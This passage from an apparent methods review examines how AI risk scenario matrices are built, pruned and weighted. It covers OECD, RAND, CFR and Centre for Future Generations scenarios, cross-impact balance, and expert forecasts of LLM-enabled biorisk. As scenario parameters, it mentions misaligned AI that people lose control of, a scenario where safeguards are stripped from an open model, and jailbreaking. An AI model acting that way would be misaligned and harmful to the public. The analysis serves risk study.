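The OECD prepared its scenarios for an October 2024 meeting on the future of global AI governance, which included OECD members, non-member countries, business and trade unions (OECD, 2024). Much of the material came from an expert group that had already ranked more than 100 possible benefits, risks and policy priorities (OECD, 2025). One axis of the scenarios is how far the global system puts safety and responsibility first, and the other is how far it promotes inclusion and access. The OECD describes an ideal scenario in which the system achieves both, a worst case in which it achieves neither, and two in which it pursues one at the expense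 of the other.

This suits governments discussing what to aim for, but it would be hard to use for forecasting risk. Both axes concern governance, so fast and slow technical progress end up in the same cell. The axes also describe success instead of policy. AI in the ideal scenario is trustworthy and benefits everyone, so its risk is low by definition. A usable column would describe something governments do, such as testing models before release, and leave open whether it works.

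RAND's grid has the same difficulty. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight futures by combining two levels of centralisation in AGI development with four geopolitical outcomes. Either one actor leads development or several race. AGI then strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries or weakens both, or development halts before anyone has AGI. In "The New '90s", for example, the United States leads alone and gains power. In "The Wild Frontier", many actors have AGI, and the United States and its adversaries all lose power. Pavel and colleagues revised the set after 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts, and chose futures for their impact rather than their likelihood.

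The geopolitical axis describes outcomes, so a reader who wants to know what export controls would achieve has to look in the scenario narratives. In the scenario where a coalition of democracies leads, for example, the United States and its allies restrict access to chips, and their rivals fall behind. Pavel and colleagues also acknowledge that the axes are "not fully independent", since cheap training spreads AGI to more actors and strict chip controls concentrate it. They considered another outcome, in which the United States and its adversaries gain equally relative to everyone else, but merged it with the scenarios where one of them wins. A planner in India or Brazil would probably have kept it separate.

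CFR came closest to using an axis that technology helps determine. It asked experts to place the world of 2035 on two scales from 0 to 100. The first measures how many actors can build frontier AI, from two or three to dozens. The second measures how fragmented governance is, from common rules enforced across all major countries to a separate framework in each. Combining the two scales gives four scenarios.

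| | Coherent governance | Fragmented governance |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated capability** | Regulated Bipolarity | Contested Hegemony |
| **Diffused capability** | Inclusive Governance | Fragmented Multipolarity |

Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026, of which 237 covered every section. CFR recruited by email from its own members and a network of foreign policy institutes, and 84% of respondents were based in North America. On governance they mostly agreed. More than 80% scored coherence below 50, over half scored it below 30, and the mean was 32. (The questionnaire puts full coherence at 0 and full fragmentation at 100, and the published results reverse this. Anyone who reads the mean of 32 against the questionnaire will think the experts were fairly optimistic.)

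The experts split over who will be able to build frontier AI, with 46% expecting concentration and 54% expecting diffusion. Only 10% gave a score between 40 and 60, so the average answer would describe a world that hardly anyone expects. Brandt and Segal suggest that the experts disagree about scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data and computing power, or that they understand diffusion differently. The wording is easy to misunderstand because the scale counts "actors" without distinguishing companies from countries. In 2026, a respondent could already count more than three companies near the frontier, but only two countries.

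The majority for diffusion also depends on the age of CFR's members. Of the 65 respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 53% of the 64 aged 50 to 64 and only 32% of the 95 aged 65 or over. Without the oldest group, about 57% expected concentration, which reverses the result. A share of respondents isn't a probability in any case, and this one would be an unreliable basis for weighting the columns.

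CFR also asked how much certain events would shift these estimates if they happened within three years. More than 70% of respondents thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. CFR calls an accident the "most likely trigger for change", but the answers don't fully support this. Respondents rated the effect of an accident if one occurred, not its likelihood, and a binding treaty also scored above 70%. Respondents expected some events to affect both capability and governance. If the United States and China came into conflict, 53% thought capability would become more concentrated and 53% thought governance would become more fragmented.

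The number of developers is hard to place in a governance column because it depends on training costs as well as policy. If the technical rows already include a fall in those costs, the columns should cover only the factors that governments and companies control, such as export controls, mergers and decisions to publish a model. CFR's scale can't separate the effects of cost and policy. It also doesn't specify how capable frontier AI will be in 2035, so "diffused" could mean dozens of actors with slightly better chatbots or dozens with superintelligence.

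### Classifying the position in late 2026

An easy way to test a set of columns is to try classifying the present with it. Le and colleagues record an instrument's type, legal status and normative character (broadly, whether it obliges or recommends) in separate fields. The following classification treats five measures in a similar way, as of late November 2026.

| Measure | Legal force | Whom it covers | Status |
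|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Binding, with fines | Companies that offer such models in the EU, wherever they are based | In force, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Six American companies | Signed in September 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding | Developers of frontier models | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel | Political agreement | Two governments | Agreed in September 2026 |
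| US rule on chip exports through third countries | Binding | Exporters of advanced AI chips | In force since 19 November 2026 |

Two careful coders could agree on every entry and still put the world in different columns. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can now fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. One coder may record strong enforcement as soon as the power exists, while another waits for the Commission to use it. They could also disagree about whether regulation is getting stricter. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Within a few weeks, EU regulation became stricter for companies that build general-purpose models and looser for those that use AI in areas such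 as recruitment.

The White House accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026). A coder who classifies the accord by content will find outside audits, a fairly demanding measure, but one who goes by legal force will find nothing that obliges companies to carry them out. A firm that advertised an audit and skipped it might still face a claim that it had misled its customers. A state law requiring the same audit would have legal force, but only over companies within that state's reach. A coder working in November also has to decide whether to count the RAISE Act, which has been enacted but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026).

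The US–China dialogue leaves the most room for disagreement, partly because the two governments call it different things. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts from September. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for SI incidents, while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents. President Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, but a coder who took the term in its usual sense would conclude that the channel covers only systems that don't exist yet.

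The US-China dialogue became somewhat more specific in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on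 "minimum guardrails", but the phrase is too vague to code.

On the day of the meeting, a new American export rule came into force. It requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts US-based companies, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. It is meant to stop Chinese firms from using the chips through data centres abroad, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Analysts quoted in Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026) saw few concrete American gains from the summit, and China's foreign ministry gave no details or timeline for the action plan on relations that the two leaders had agreed to draw up.

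If the matrix has a single driver called "US–China relations", one coder could reasonably record cooperation in November 2026 and another rivalry, and they would never settle the disagreement because both happened in the same week. Separate drivers for agreement and rivalry remove most of this problem. The Centre's condition for an agreement is plainly unmet, since the two governments are talking but neither has accepted a binding limit on development. Its condition for escalating rivalry is harder to judge. It requires each government to have launched big projects, such as investments of more than $10 billion, to outpace the other in a race for decisive strategic advantage. Coders can check the money, but they will have to infer the purpose, which the chip rule doesn't establish.

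However, the strict definition of an agreement misses partial progress. It was not met before the dialogue began, and it would still not be met if the incident channel worked perfectly for ten years. An intermediate state would make the column more informative. It could require, for instance, that both governments have used the channel for a real incident and that each has shared test results on at least one unreleased model.

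A coder who has to choose a single column for late 2026 also needs a rule for combining the measures. A better rule than counting laws, which would favor whichever government legislates most, is to identify the strictest obligation that a public authority can enforce against each frontier developer today. Under that rule, an American company that offers its models in the EU is already bound by law, the accord adds nothing, and New York's law starts to count in January. The talks with China restrict no developer. Late 2026 therefore belongs in a column for binding regional law without international limits. Regional law offers some protection against harm from products on sale in Europe, but much less against a dangerous system that a company in California or Hangzhou uses only internally.

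## Combining the drivers and removing inconsistent combinations

After defining the states of each driver, an analyst has to decide which drivers to cross. Exercises for executives and officials often cross just two, because two drivers with two states each make four futures, about as many as a meeting can discuss. Sets of four are still common. *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (Snyder, 2026) offers four to business leaders after six months of AI news that Snyder thinks often points in very different directions.

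### Choosing two axes

Planners usually choose the two axes by scoring each candidate driver on importance, meaning how much the outcome depends on which way the driver goes, and uncertainty, meaning how unsure they are about which way that will be. For AI risk in 2030, the existence of downloadable models that write good code is important but nearly certain, so it belongs in all four futures as background. Whether the United States and China will accept binding limits is both important and uncertain, so it could be an axis. The two axes should also be able to vary separately, or some of the four futures will be nearly impossible.

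The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2025) uses two axes, the pace of AI progress and the readiness of workers and companies to adapt, according to Kommersant's *ИИ заступает на смену*, a Russian newspaper report on the study.

| | Ready to adapt | Poorly prepared |
|---|---|---|
| **Exponential AI progress** | Supercharged Progress: many occupations vanish, new ones appear quickly, and people direct large numbers of AI agents | Age of Displacement: companies automate to cover missing skills, and whole occupations disappear |
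| **Incremental AI progress** | Co-Pilot Economy: AI speeds up routine tasks and complements workers | Stalled Progress: productivity grows patchily, and the gains go to places with AI expertise |

A grid this small lets a reader hold one driver fixed and vary the other. Kommersant reports that only one of the four futures limits worker displacement, and judging by the descriptions, this must be the Co-Pilot Economy. Training therefore keeps displacement low only if AI progress is incremental.

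The drawback is that every other driver has to be set in the scenario narratives. In Supercharged Progress, regulation and social protection fail to keep up with the technology, and inequality grows. That outcome was a choice, and the grid has no cell for fast progress with a prepared workforce and regulation that keeps pace. The labels can also mislead. AI improves steadily in Stalled Progress but stops improving in the OECD's stall, so an analyst who matched the two by name would be comparing different scenarios.

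As a remedy, O'Reilly's *Scenario Planning for AI and the Jobless Future* recommends repeating the exercise with other uncertainties and looking for actions that make sense in every quadrant. This works for a few drivers, but the number of grids grows quickly. The *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) names five uncertainties about advanced AI: what it can do, who owns it, how safe it is, how people use it and the geopolitical context. Five drivers make ten pairs, so an analyst would need ten grids with forty quadrants in total, and none would show three drivers acting together. GO-Science wrote five scenarios instead. It has since revised them in *AI Scenarios 2030* because capabilities, investment and geopolitics had changed since 2023.

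### Checking combinations in pairs

Morphological analysis keeps all the drivers. The analyst lists each driver's possible states, forms every combination of them and discards the inconsistent ones. Checking whole combinations quickly becomes impractical as drivers are added, so analysts check pairs of states. Nine true-or-false drivers give 512 combinations but only 144 pairs of states to check (36 pairs of drivers, with four pairs of states each). Each inconsistent pair rules out every combination that contains it, which is a quarter of the 512.

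Some pairs of driver values are contradictory by definition. For example, a developer can't be a year ahead of all its rivals while one of them is level with it. Other pairs only seem unlikely, such as a strict treaty between governments that distrust each other. Deleting an unlikely pair assigns it zero probability, when a low probability would usually be more accurate.

Pairwise checks can also miss conflicts among three drivers. Suppose one company has a long lead, its algorithms leak freely, and its rivals have just as much computing power. Any two of these can coexist, but all three together are hard to sustain. The company can keep its lead despite leaks if its rivals have less computing power, or despite equally equipped rivals if its algorithms stay secret.

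*Cross-impact balance*, a method that Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, asks whether the states in a combination support one another, which is a stricter test than whether they can coexist. Experts score how strongly each state of one driver promotes or hinders each state of another, typically from −3 to +3. In symbols, let $s$ be a combination and $s_i$ the state that driver $i$ takes in it, and let $I_{ij}(s_i, k)$ be the score for how that state affects state $k$ of driver $j$. Adding these scores over all the other drivers gives $T_j(k)$, the total support for state $k$:

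$$T_j(k) = \sum_{i \neq j} I_{ij}(s_i, k)$$

A combination is consistent if every driver is in the state with the most support, with ties allowed. The following invented scores cover three drivers with two states each. The opposite state gets the same score with the sign reversed, so a score of +2 for a race means −2 for no race.

| If this holds | Support for fast AI progress | Support for a US–China race | Support for a binding treaty |
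|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | | +2 | +1 |
| Slow progress | | −1 | −1 |
| Race | +2 | | −2 |
| No race | −1 | | +2 |
| Treaty | −3 | −2 | |
| No treaty | +1 | +1 | |

The combination of fast progress, a race and no treaty is consistent, because each state has more support than its alternative. Fast progress gets +2 from the race and +1 from the absence of a treaty, a total of +3. The race also gets +3. A treaty gets +1 from fast progress, which alarms governments, and −2 from the race, a total of −1, so its absence has more support. The only other consistent combination of the eight is slow progress, no race and a treaty.

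The method has therefore rejected slow progress with neither a race nor a treaty, which is an ordinary future. The combination fails because calm relations support a treaty at +2, while slow progress opposes one at only −1. If the experts had scored calm relations at +1, all the totals would be zero and the combination would survive on ties. Because a single point can decide whether a combination survives, users should vary the scores before trusting the result. Consistency here also means roughly that a combination would persist if the listed drivers were the only forces acting on it. An inconsistent combination can still last for years, and a government can deliberately maintain one.

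Adding the scores also assumes that one driver's effect doesn't depend on another's. Analysts can relax this assumption with rules for particular combinations. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026), which models Germany's energy transition, adds an extra point to the effect of fast permitting on grid construction when public acceptance is also high. An AI matrix would need many such rules if the value of a safety law depends on how fast AI advances, as seems likely.

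### From 512 combinations to ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations has published its procedure in enough detail for readers to check it, though its tables list only 22 of the 25 parameters it says it started with. It wanted the nine it kept to be as causally independent as possible, so it dropped some as "upstream", because they matter mainly through their effect on others, and some as "downstream", because they mostly follow from others. For example, a shortage of AI chips is upstream of automated AI research, and job losses are downstream of it.

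This choice removed most of the possible combinations, since twenty-five true-or-false parameters would make about 33.6 million and nine make 512. It also removed some factors that governments can act on directly, such as security at AI companies. The Centre classed security as upstream because poor security matters mostly by letting models leak and helping China catch up. Leaving it out avoids duplication, but the remaining nine parameters can't show what a law requiring better security would achieve.

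The Centre then used four exclusion rules as part of a loose, heuristic review. Applying them as strict filters shows how many combinations they can remove.

| Excluded combination | The Centre's reason | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 512 |
| No automated AI research and no scalable alignment | Misalignment matters less if AI is less capable | 384 |
| No automated AI research, but an escalating US–China rivalry | Governments would not race without such gains | 320 |
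| Powerful open-weight models and inadequate guardrails | Relevance to policy, and a manageable number of scenarios | 240 |
| A clear front-runner, a narrow US lead over China and no safety treaty | The lead can't be both clear and narrow | 210 |

*Scalable alignment* means a known method for making AI systems share their developer's goals even when people can no longer judge the systems' work. Automated research, alignment and rivalry can combine in eight ways, of which five remain after the inconsistent ones are removed. The front-runner, the US lead and the treaty also combine in eight ways, of which seven remain. Open-weight models and guardrails combine in four ways, of which three remain. No rule applies to the ninth parameter, economically useful AI agents, so it keeps both its values. The final count is therefore 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210 combinations.

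Two of the rules exclude combinations for reasons other than impossibility. The Centre says it left out a combination involving open-weight models because it was less relevant, not because it was unlikely. It justifies its alignment rule by arguing that the alignment question is less critical without automated research. If only the other two rules apply, 336 combinations remain.

Taken literally, the alignment rule takes the worlds without automated research, deletes those without an alignment method, and keeps those in which somebody has found one. The deleted worlds include that of April 2025, when the Centre finished its scenarios. They also seem to include the Centre's own Plateau scenario, which mentions no such discovery. If alignment hardly matters without automated research, it would make more sense to merge the combinations that differ only in alignment. Merging would give the same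 total of 210 without excluding these worlds.

The wording of the open-weight rule does not match its coding. The Centre says it drops worlds where powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse, but its coding drops worlds where such models exist and guardrails are inadequate, which is where misuse is most likely. On a plain reading, the coding would remove Decentralised Mayhem, a published ending in which a research group strips the safeguards from an open model and a wave of automated hacking follows. Part of the confusion arises because the guardrails parameter covers closed models and biological design tools, so none of the nine parameters records the misuse of an open model. Both versions of the rule remove one of four combinations, so the total is the same.

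The combination that the front-runner rule removes comes closest to a contradiction in terms. An American developer that is at least a year ahead of everyone is also at least a year ahead of China. But the Centre's table defines a narrow US lead as less than one year, which includes negative leads. A Chinese developer two years ahead of everyone would satisfy both conditions, so the rule removes every world in which China has a long lead and there is no treaty. The Centre may consider these worlds implausible, but it justifies the rule as a matter of consistency.

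The rivalry rule is a forecast about how governments behave. The US and Chinese governments could each spend heavily because they expect AI to automate research, then discover that it doesn't. Such a race might be quite dangerous, since both sides would have skipped precautions and gained nothing.

The rules also leave many odd combinations in place. Of the 210, 48 contain both an escalating rivalry and a binding treaty, and 84 contain AI that triples the speed of AI research but isn't a useful agent, meaning it can't reliably do ordinary workplace tasks of more than five steps. Excluding both kinds would leave 102. The odd combinations aren't strictly contradictory, though. Each parameter records whether something happened, not when, so a scenario in which a race ends in a treaty counts as having both.

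The Centre reduced the surviving combinations to about ten narratives through discussion, or about 21 combinations per narrative if all 210 survived. It picked world states it considered essential and asked whether changing the other parameters would matter to decision-makers. One such state was an escalating contest in which AI automates research, the United States is barely ahead of China, and no treaty exists. With the rivalry parameter set to true, twelve of the 210 combinations fit this description, and scalable alignment exists in six of them.

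Those twelve may well be one future in a story about geopolitics, but the alignment parameter probably matters more than any other in the list for estimating the chance that people lose control of AI. Combinations that share a cell in a risk matrix should have similar risks, and combinations with similar plots can have different risks.

Later changes moved the scenarios further from the original combinations. The Centre had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but after comments from its expert group it added an ending in which the two blocs settle into a long standoff. None of the nine parameters records whether a war occurs, so they don't capture the main difference between those endings. The Centre published five scenarios with two endings each and chose not to give them likelihoods.

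The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* reduces the nine parameters to two axes for presentation. It arranges the five scenarios by whether automated research makes progress fast or gradual, and by whether one dominant actor or several competitors lead development. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, concede that these dimensions are "not precisely defined" and that each scenario's position is approximate. The reduction also loses considerable detail. If automated research stands for "fast" and a clear front-runner for "centralised", 96 of the 210 combinations fall into the fast, decentralised quadrant, including some with a binding treaty, some with an arms race, and some with both or neither. The axes can help readers choose which scenario to read, but the quadrants are unsuitable for risk estimates.

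### Surveys and simulated experts

In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) tried to base the pruning on more data. They described AI's future with 14 dimensions, such as the speed of AI takeoff and the strength of corporate safety standards. They report 47 possible conditions across these dimensions, although the counts per dimension that they multiply to get 15,116,544 combinations add up to 46. They collected 42 surveys on the impact of each condition and 79 on its likelihood, from respondents who ranged from AI safety researchers to people with basic knowledge. They then averaged the scores of each pair of conditions and used a clustering algorithm to sort the pairs into four scenarios.

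Averaging the likelihoods of two conditions doesn't show whether they can occur together. In one of the study's examples, artificial general intelligence has a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive takeoff has 0.55, so the pair gets 0.53. If these were probabilities, the chance of both could not exceed 0.51, and it would be about 0.28 if they were independent. By the same method, monopoly control of AI combined with decentralised, widely accessible AI would score 0.56, higher than the study's example, although the two can hardly coexist. The scores aren't probabilities, because the three timelines for advanced AI (under 20 years, 20 to 40, and over 40) exclude one another but their likelihoods add up to 1.51.

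Kilian and colleagues also asked respondents to judge each condition independently, so the survey contains no direct judgements about pairs. They report 1,120 pairs after removing redundant and inconsistent ones, but 47 conditions can form only 1,081 distinct pairs, so some pairs must appear twice or match a condition with itself. The clustering mostly sorted conditions from low scores to high, and the resulting scenarios run from a mild future with weak, decentralised AI to a severe one with a fast takeoff and an arms race. Like the five climate scenarios, they lie along a diagonal, so they can't be used to separate the effect of the takeoff from the effect of the race.

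The ratings are more useful for choosing axes. Respondents put the impact of international cooperation at 0.13 and of an arms race at 0.86, a gap of 0.73 within one dimension. The next largest gap, 0.68, is between a slow and a fast takeoff. No state of either dimension scored above 0.67 for likelihood, so respondents were far from sure about either. Axes are usually chosen for their importance and uncertainty, so the survey supports crossing one technical driver, takeoff speed, with one governance driver, competition between developers and states. However, the opinions are four years old, which is a long time in this field.

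Cross-impact balance needs far more judgements than a survey of single conditions. The energy model by Ross and Ross has 15 factors with three states each, so a complete table has 15 × 14 × 9 = 1,890 scores. Few experts would be willing to provide that many. Ross and Ross used a single language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to simulate all five members of an expert panel, on policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. (One of the two authors works at Google.) They prompted the simulated experts to argue and not to agree too quickly. The simulated experts chose the factors, scored the effects and attached a confidence level to each score.

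The software then ran 10,000 simulations of Germany from 2025 to 2050, changing the scores at random each time and varying them more where confidence was low. This partly addresses the fragility of the three-driver example, because a future that depends on one exact score appears in fewer runs. A second simulated panel, made up of ten stakeholders, chose a preferred pathway, and a third turned it into figures for energy models. Human workshops rarely leave a record like these transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words and let anyone look up the argument behind a particular score.

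The scores can be wrong even when the reasoning behind them is recorded. Ross and Ross report no comparison with human experts, and their paper has not been peer-reviewed. Five characters played by one model share its training and presumably its blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people. Ross and Ross mention that different models could play the different experts. This would help somewhat, though models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes. The random changes don't correct such mistakes either, because if the model overrates a policy's effect by two points, the simulations will scatter around the wrong value.

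The demonstration also covers a much better understood subject than AI risk. Germany has decades of data on power stations, prices and emissions, whereas nobody has observed how a treaty would affect superhuman AI. Ross and Ross point out that their method searches for stable combinations and doesn't explicitly model abrupt breaks between regimes. A large part of an AI matrix's purpose is to cover such breaks, for example a sudden jump in capability or the theft of a leading model. Ross and Ross also warn that a combination can pass the consistency test and still make a poor story.

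A fair test would have the model fill in a cross-impact table that human experts have already scored, without seeing their scores, and compare which combinations remain in each case. If most of the same combinations remained, the model could at least save a human panel a great deal of time. But human experts disagree widely about AI risk, so even a perfect match with one panel would not show that the panel was right.

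## Assigning probabilities to the cells

Every combination that survives the pruning needs two numbers: the probability that the world ends up in that cell, and the probability of serious harm if it does. Multiplying the two for each cell and adding up the products gives the total risk. With $t$ for a technical state, $g$ for a governance state and $H$ for the harm, the formula is

$$P(H) = \sum_{t}\sum_{g} P(t)\,P(g \mid t)\,P(H \mid t, g)$$

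The vertical bar means "given". The middle term is the probability of a governance state given the pace of technical progress, so the formula allows for governments that react to what AI developers do.

The following example is invented. Slow, steady and accelerating progress have probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Weak, national and international governance have probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which for simplicity do not depend on the pace of progress. The cells show the probability of an AI catastrophe by a fixed date.

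| | Weak governance (0.4) | National governance (0.4) | International governance (0.2) | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress (0.25)** | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1.4% |
| **Steady progress (0.5)** | 8% | 4% | 2% | 5.2% |
| **Accelerating progress (0.25)** | 30% | 16% | 6% | 19.6% |

The last column averages each row using the governance probabilities. For accelerating progress, for example, 0.4 × 30% + 0.4 × 16% + 0.2 × 6% = 19.6%. Averaging the rows in the same way gives the total:

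$$0.25 \times 1.4\% + 0.5 \times 5.2\% + 0.25 \times 19.6\% = 7.85\%$$

Accelerating progress is only 25% likely but contributes 4.9 of the 7.85 percentage points of total risk. The cell that combines it with weak governance has a probability of 10% and contributes 3 points. If the risk in that cell were 50% instead of 30%, the total would rise to 9.85%, whereas doubling the risk under slow progress and international governance would add 0.05 points. A team with limited access to experts should therefore use most of it on the high-risk corner of the table, even though a scenario outside that corner is more likely.

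The formula works only if the cells don't overlap and together cover every possible future. Pruning can leave some futures out. If the discarded combinations had a joint probability of 5% and a 20% risk of harm, omitting them would understate the total risk by one percentage point. Published scenarios also often overlap. GO-Science describes its five as "not mutually exclusive", because the real future will include elements of each and could move from one to another. Forecasters would have to redefine those five, for instance by which one the world most resembles at the end of 2030, before giving them probabilities that add up to 100%.

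### Asking people for the numbers

A three-by-three table needs 13 separate judgements if its drivers are independent: two for the rows, two for the columns (the third probability on each axis follows from the other two) and nine for the harm. If governance depends on progress, forecasters have to give the column probabilities separately for each row, which raises the number to 17. There is little data from which to calculate any of them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, found only limited methods for attaching probabilities to scenarios of catastrophic AI risk, and they add that well-calibrated estimates are difficult to get from experts. (A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events she calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time.)

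Forecasters need an exact definition of the harm to give a useful probability, because the heading "catastrophe" in a matrix could cover events as different as $100 billion in damages and a large epidemic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance of a major AI-driven harm by 2050, with $100 billion in damages enough to qualify. The median superforecaster, meaning a generalist with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, gave 70%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happened, had even odds of happening by 2035, so the experts' figure for 2035 is roughly 31%. Forecasters put the probability of a large AI-assisted epidemic in a single year at around 1% or less.

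An alternative is to ask about several levels of harm at once. For MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, experts assessed 24 AI risks across five levels of severity, with and without mitigation. This approach avoids arguments about a single threshold, but a nine-cell matrix would need four judgements about harm per cell, or 36 instead of nine, and experts would probably tire long before finishing.

Most studies report the median forecast because one extreme answer has little effect on it, but putting each cell's median into the total-risk formula doesn't generally give the median total risk. Suppose three forecasters consider two equally likely cells. Anna gives risks of 1% and 9%, Ben gives 2% and 2%, and Carla gives 10% and 1%. The median in each cell is 2%, so a matrix built from medians has a total risk of 2%. But the forecasters' own totals are 5%, 2% and 5.5%, with a median of 5%. It is safer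 to have each person fill in the whole table, calculate that person's total, and then take the median of the totals. This also gives each forecaster a chance to notice if her cells imply a total she doesn't believe.

An analyst can also calculate a cell's value from a model of how the harm would happen. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events to estimate the annual probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. It assumes that AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering who could synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. Under these assumptions, the probability rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the report converts into 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. This implies about 1.4 million deaths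 per epidemic. A reader who finds that figure too high can change it and keep the rest of the model, which isn't possible with an expert estimate given without a model.

### The biological-risk study

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths. Most of the experts (59%) had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. They first gave an unconditional forecast, then revised it under 13 assumptions about what large language models (LLMs) could do. One assumption was that by early 2026 an LLM would match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of problems about experiments that have gone wrong. The institute also asked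 the experts to assume that AI had enabled a given share of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus, and to forecast the risk again with safeguards in place.

| Assumption | Median expert forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| An LLM matches the top virology team on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with measures against jailbreaking and mandatory screening of DNA and RNA orders | 0.4% |

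Jailbreaking means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. Screening would require companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to vet their customers and check orders for dangerous sequences. The 0.4% should be compared with the 1.25%, not the 1.5%, which rests on a different assumption about AI. By the experts' estimates, the two safeguards remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the capability adds, or about 90%.

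This is close to a two-by-two matrix of capability and safeguards, but it has no figure for safeguards without the dangerous capability. Without that figure, an analyst can't tell how much the same safeguards would achieve if AI helped less. The 0.3% baseline is an average over worlds with and without the capability, though it is easy to misread as the risk without it. If a single forecaster gave both 0.3% overall and 1.5% given success on the virology test, she could think success at most 20% likely, because $0.2 \times 1.5\%$ already accounts for the whole 0.3%. If she thought success 10% likely, her estimate of the risk without it would have to be about 0.17%. Analysts can use checks like this to identify forecasters who treat the baseline as one of the cells.

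Most participants had expected the virology condition to be met after 2030, but it was met almost as soon as the experts had answered. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched a group of top virologists in April 2025. If the experts stand by their conditional forecast, their estimate of the risk for 2028 should now be 1.5%.

A later survey suggests that forecasters don't see it that way. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists estimated the 2028 risk some months after the o3 result. Their median was again 0.3%, although the outcome was slightly broader and included any outbreak that did $1 trillion in damage. The panel was different, so this isn't a clean test of whether people follow their own conditional forecasts. A likely explanation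 is that when the original experts considered an LLM beating virologists by early 2026, they pictured a world in which AI was already a capable laboratory assistant. o3 passed the test without obviously bringing about that world.

The later survey was mainly designed to see how forecasters would react to a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit. For eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use LLMs, including models with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The median forecaster expected 27% of the LLM group and 12% of the internet group to complete the three core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. Virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, with medians of 40% and 30%.

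This trial, which measured a step between AI capability and harm, gives reason for caution about filling in a matrix with expert estimates, because the people who understood the laboratory work best overestimated both groups' success rates by the most. Even so, the results hardly changed the risk forecasts. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When the forecasters imagined a future trial in which 25% of the LLM group and only 5% of the internet group succeeded, the median rose to 0.7%. The trial used models from mid-2025, and results for current models could be quite different.

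Forecasters can check a prediction about a laboratory trial within months, but they can hardly check one about a rare catastrophe. If the annual risk of a large epidemic is 0.3%, the probability of ten years without one is 97%, and if the risk is 1.5%, the probability is still 86%. A decade without a large epidemic would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower figure, and the technology would have changed by then. Forecasts also vary widely before any evidence arrives. In the first round of the later survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The range was much narrower in the second round, but respondents had by then seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial results, so some of the agreement may be conformity.

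### The Metaculus workshop and the meaning of a condition

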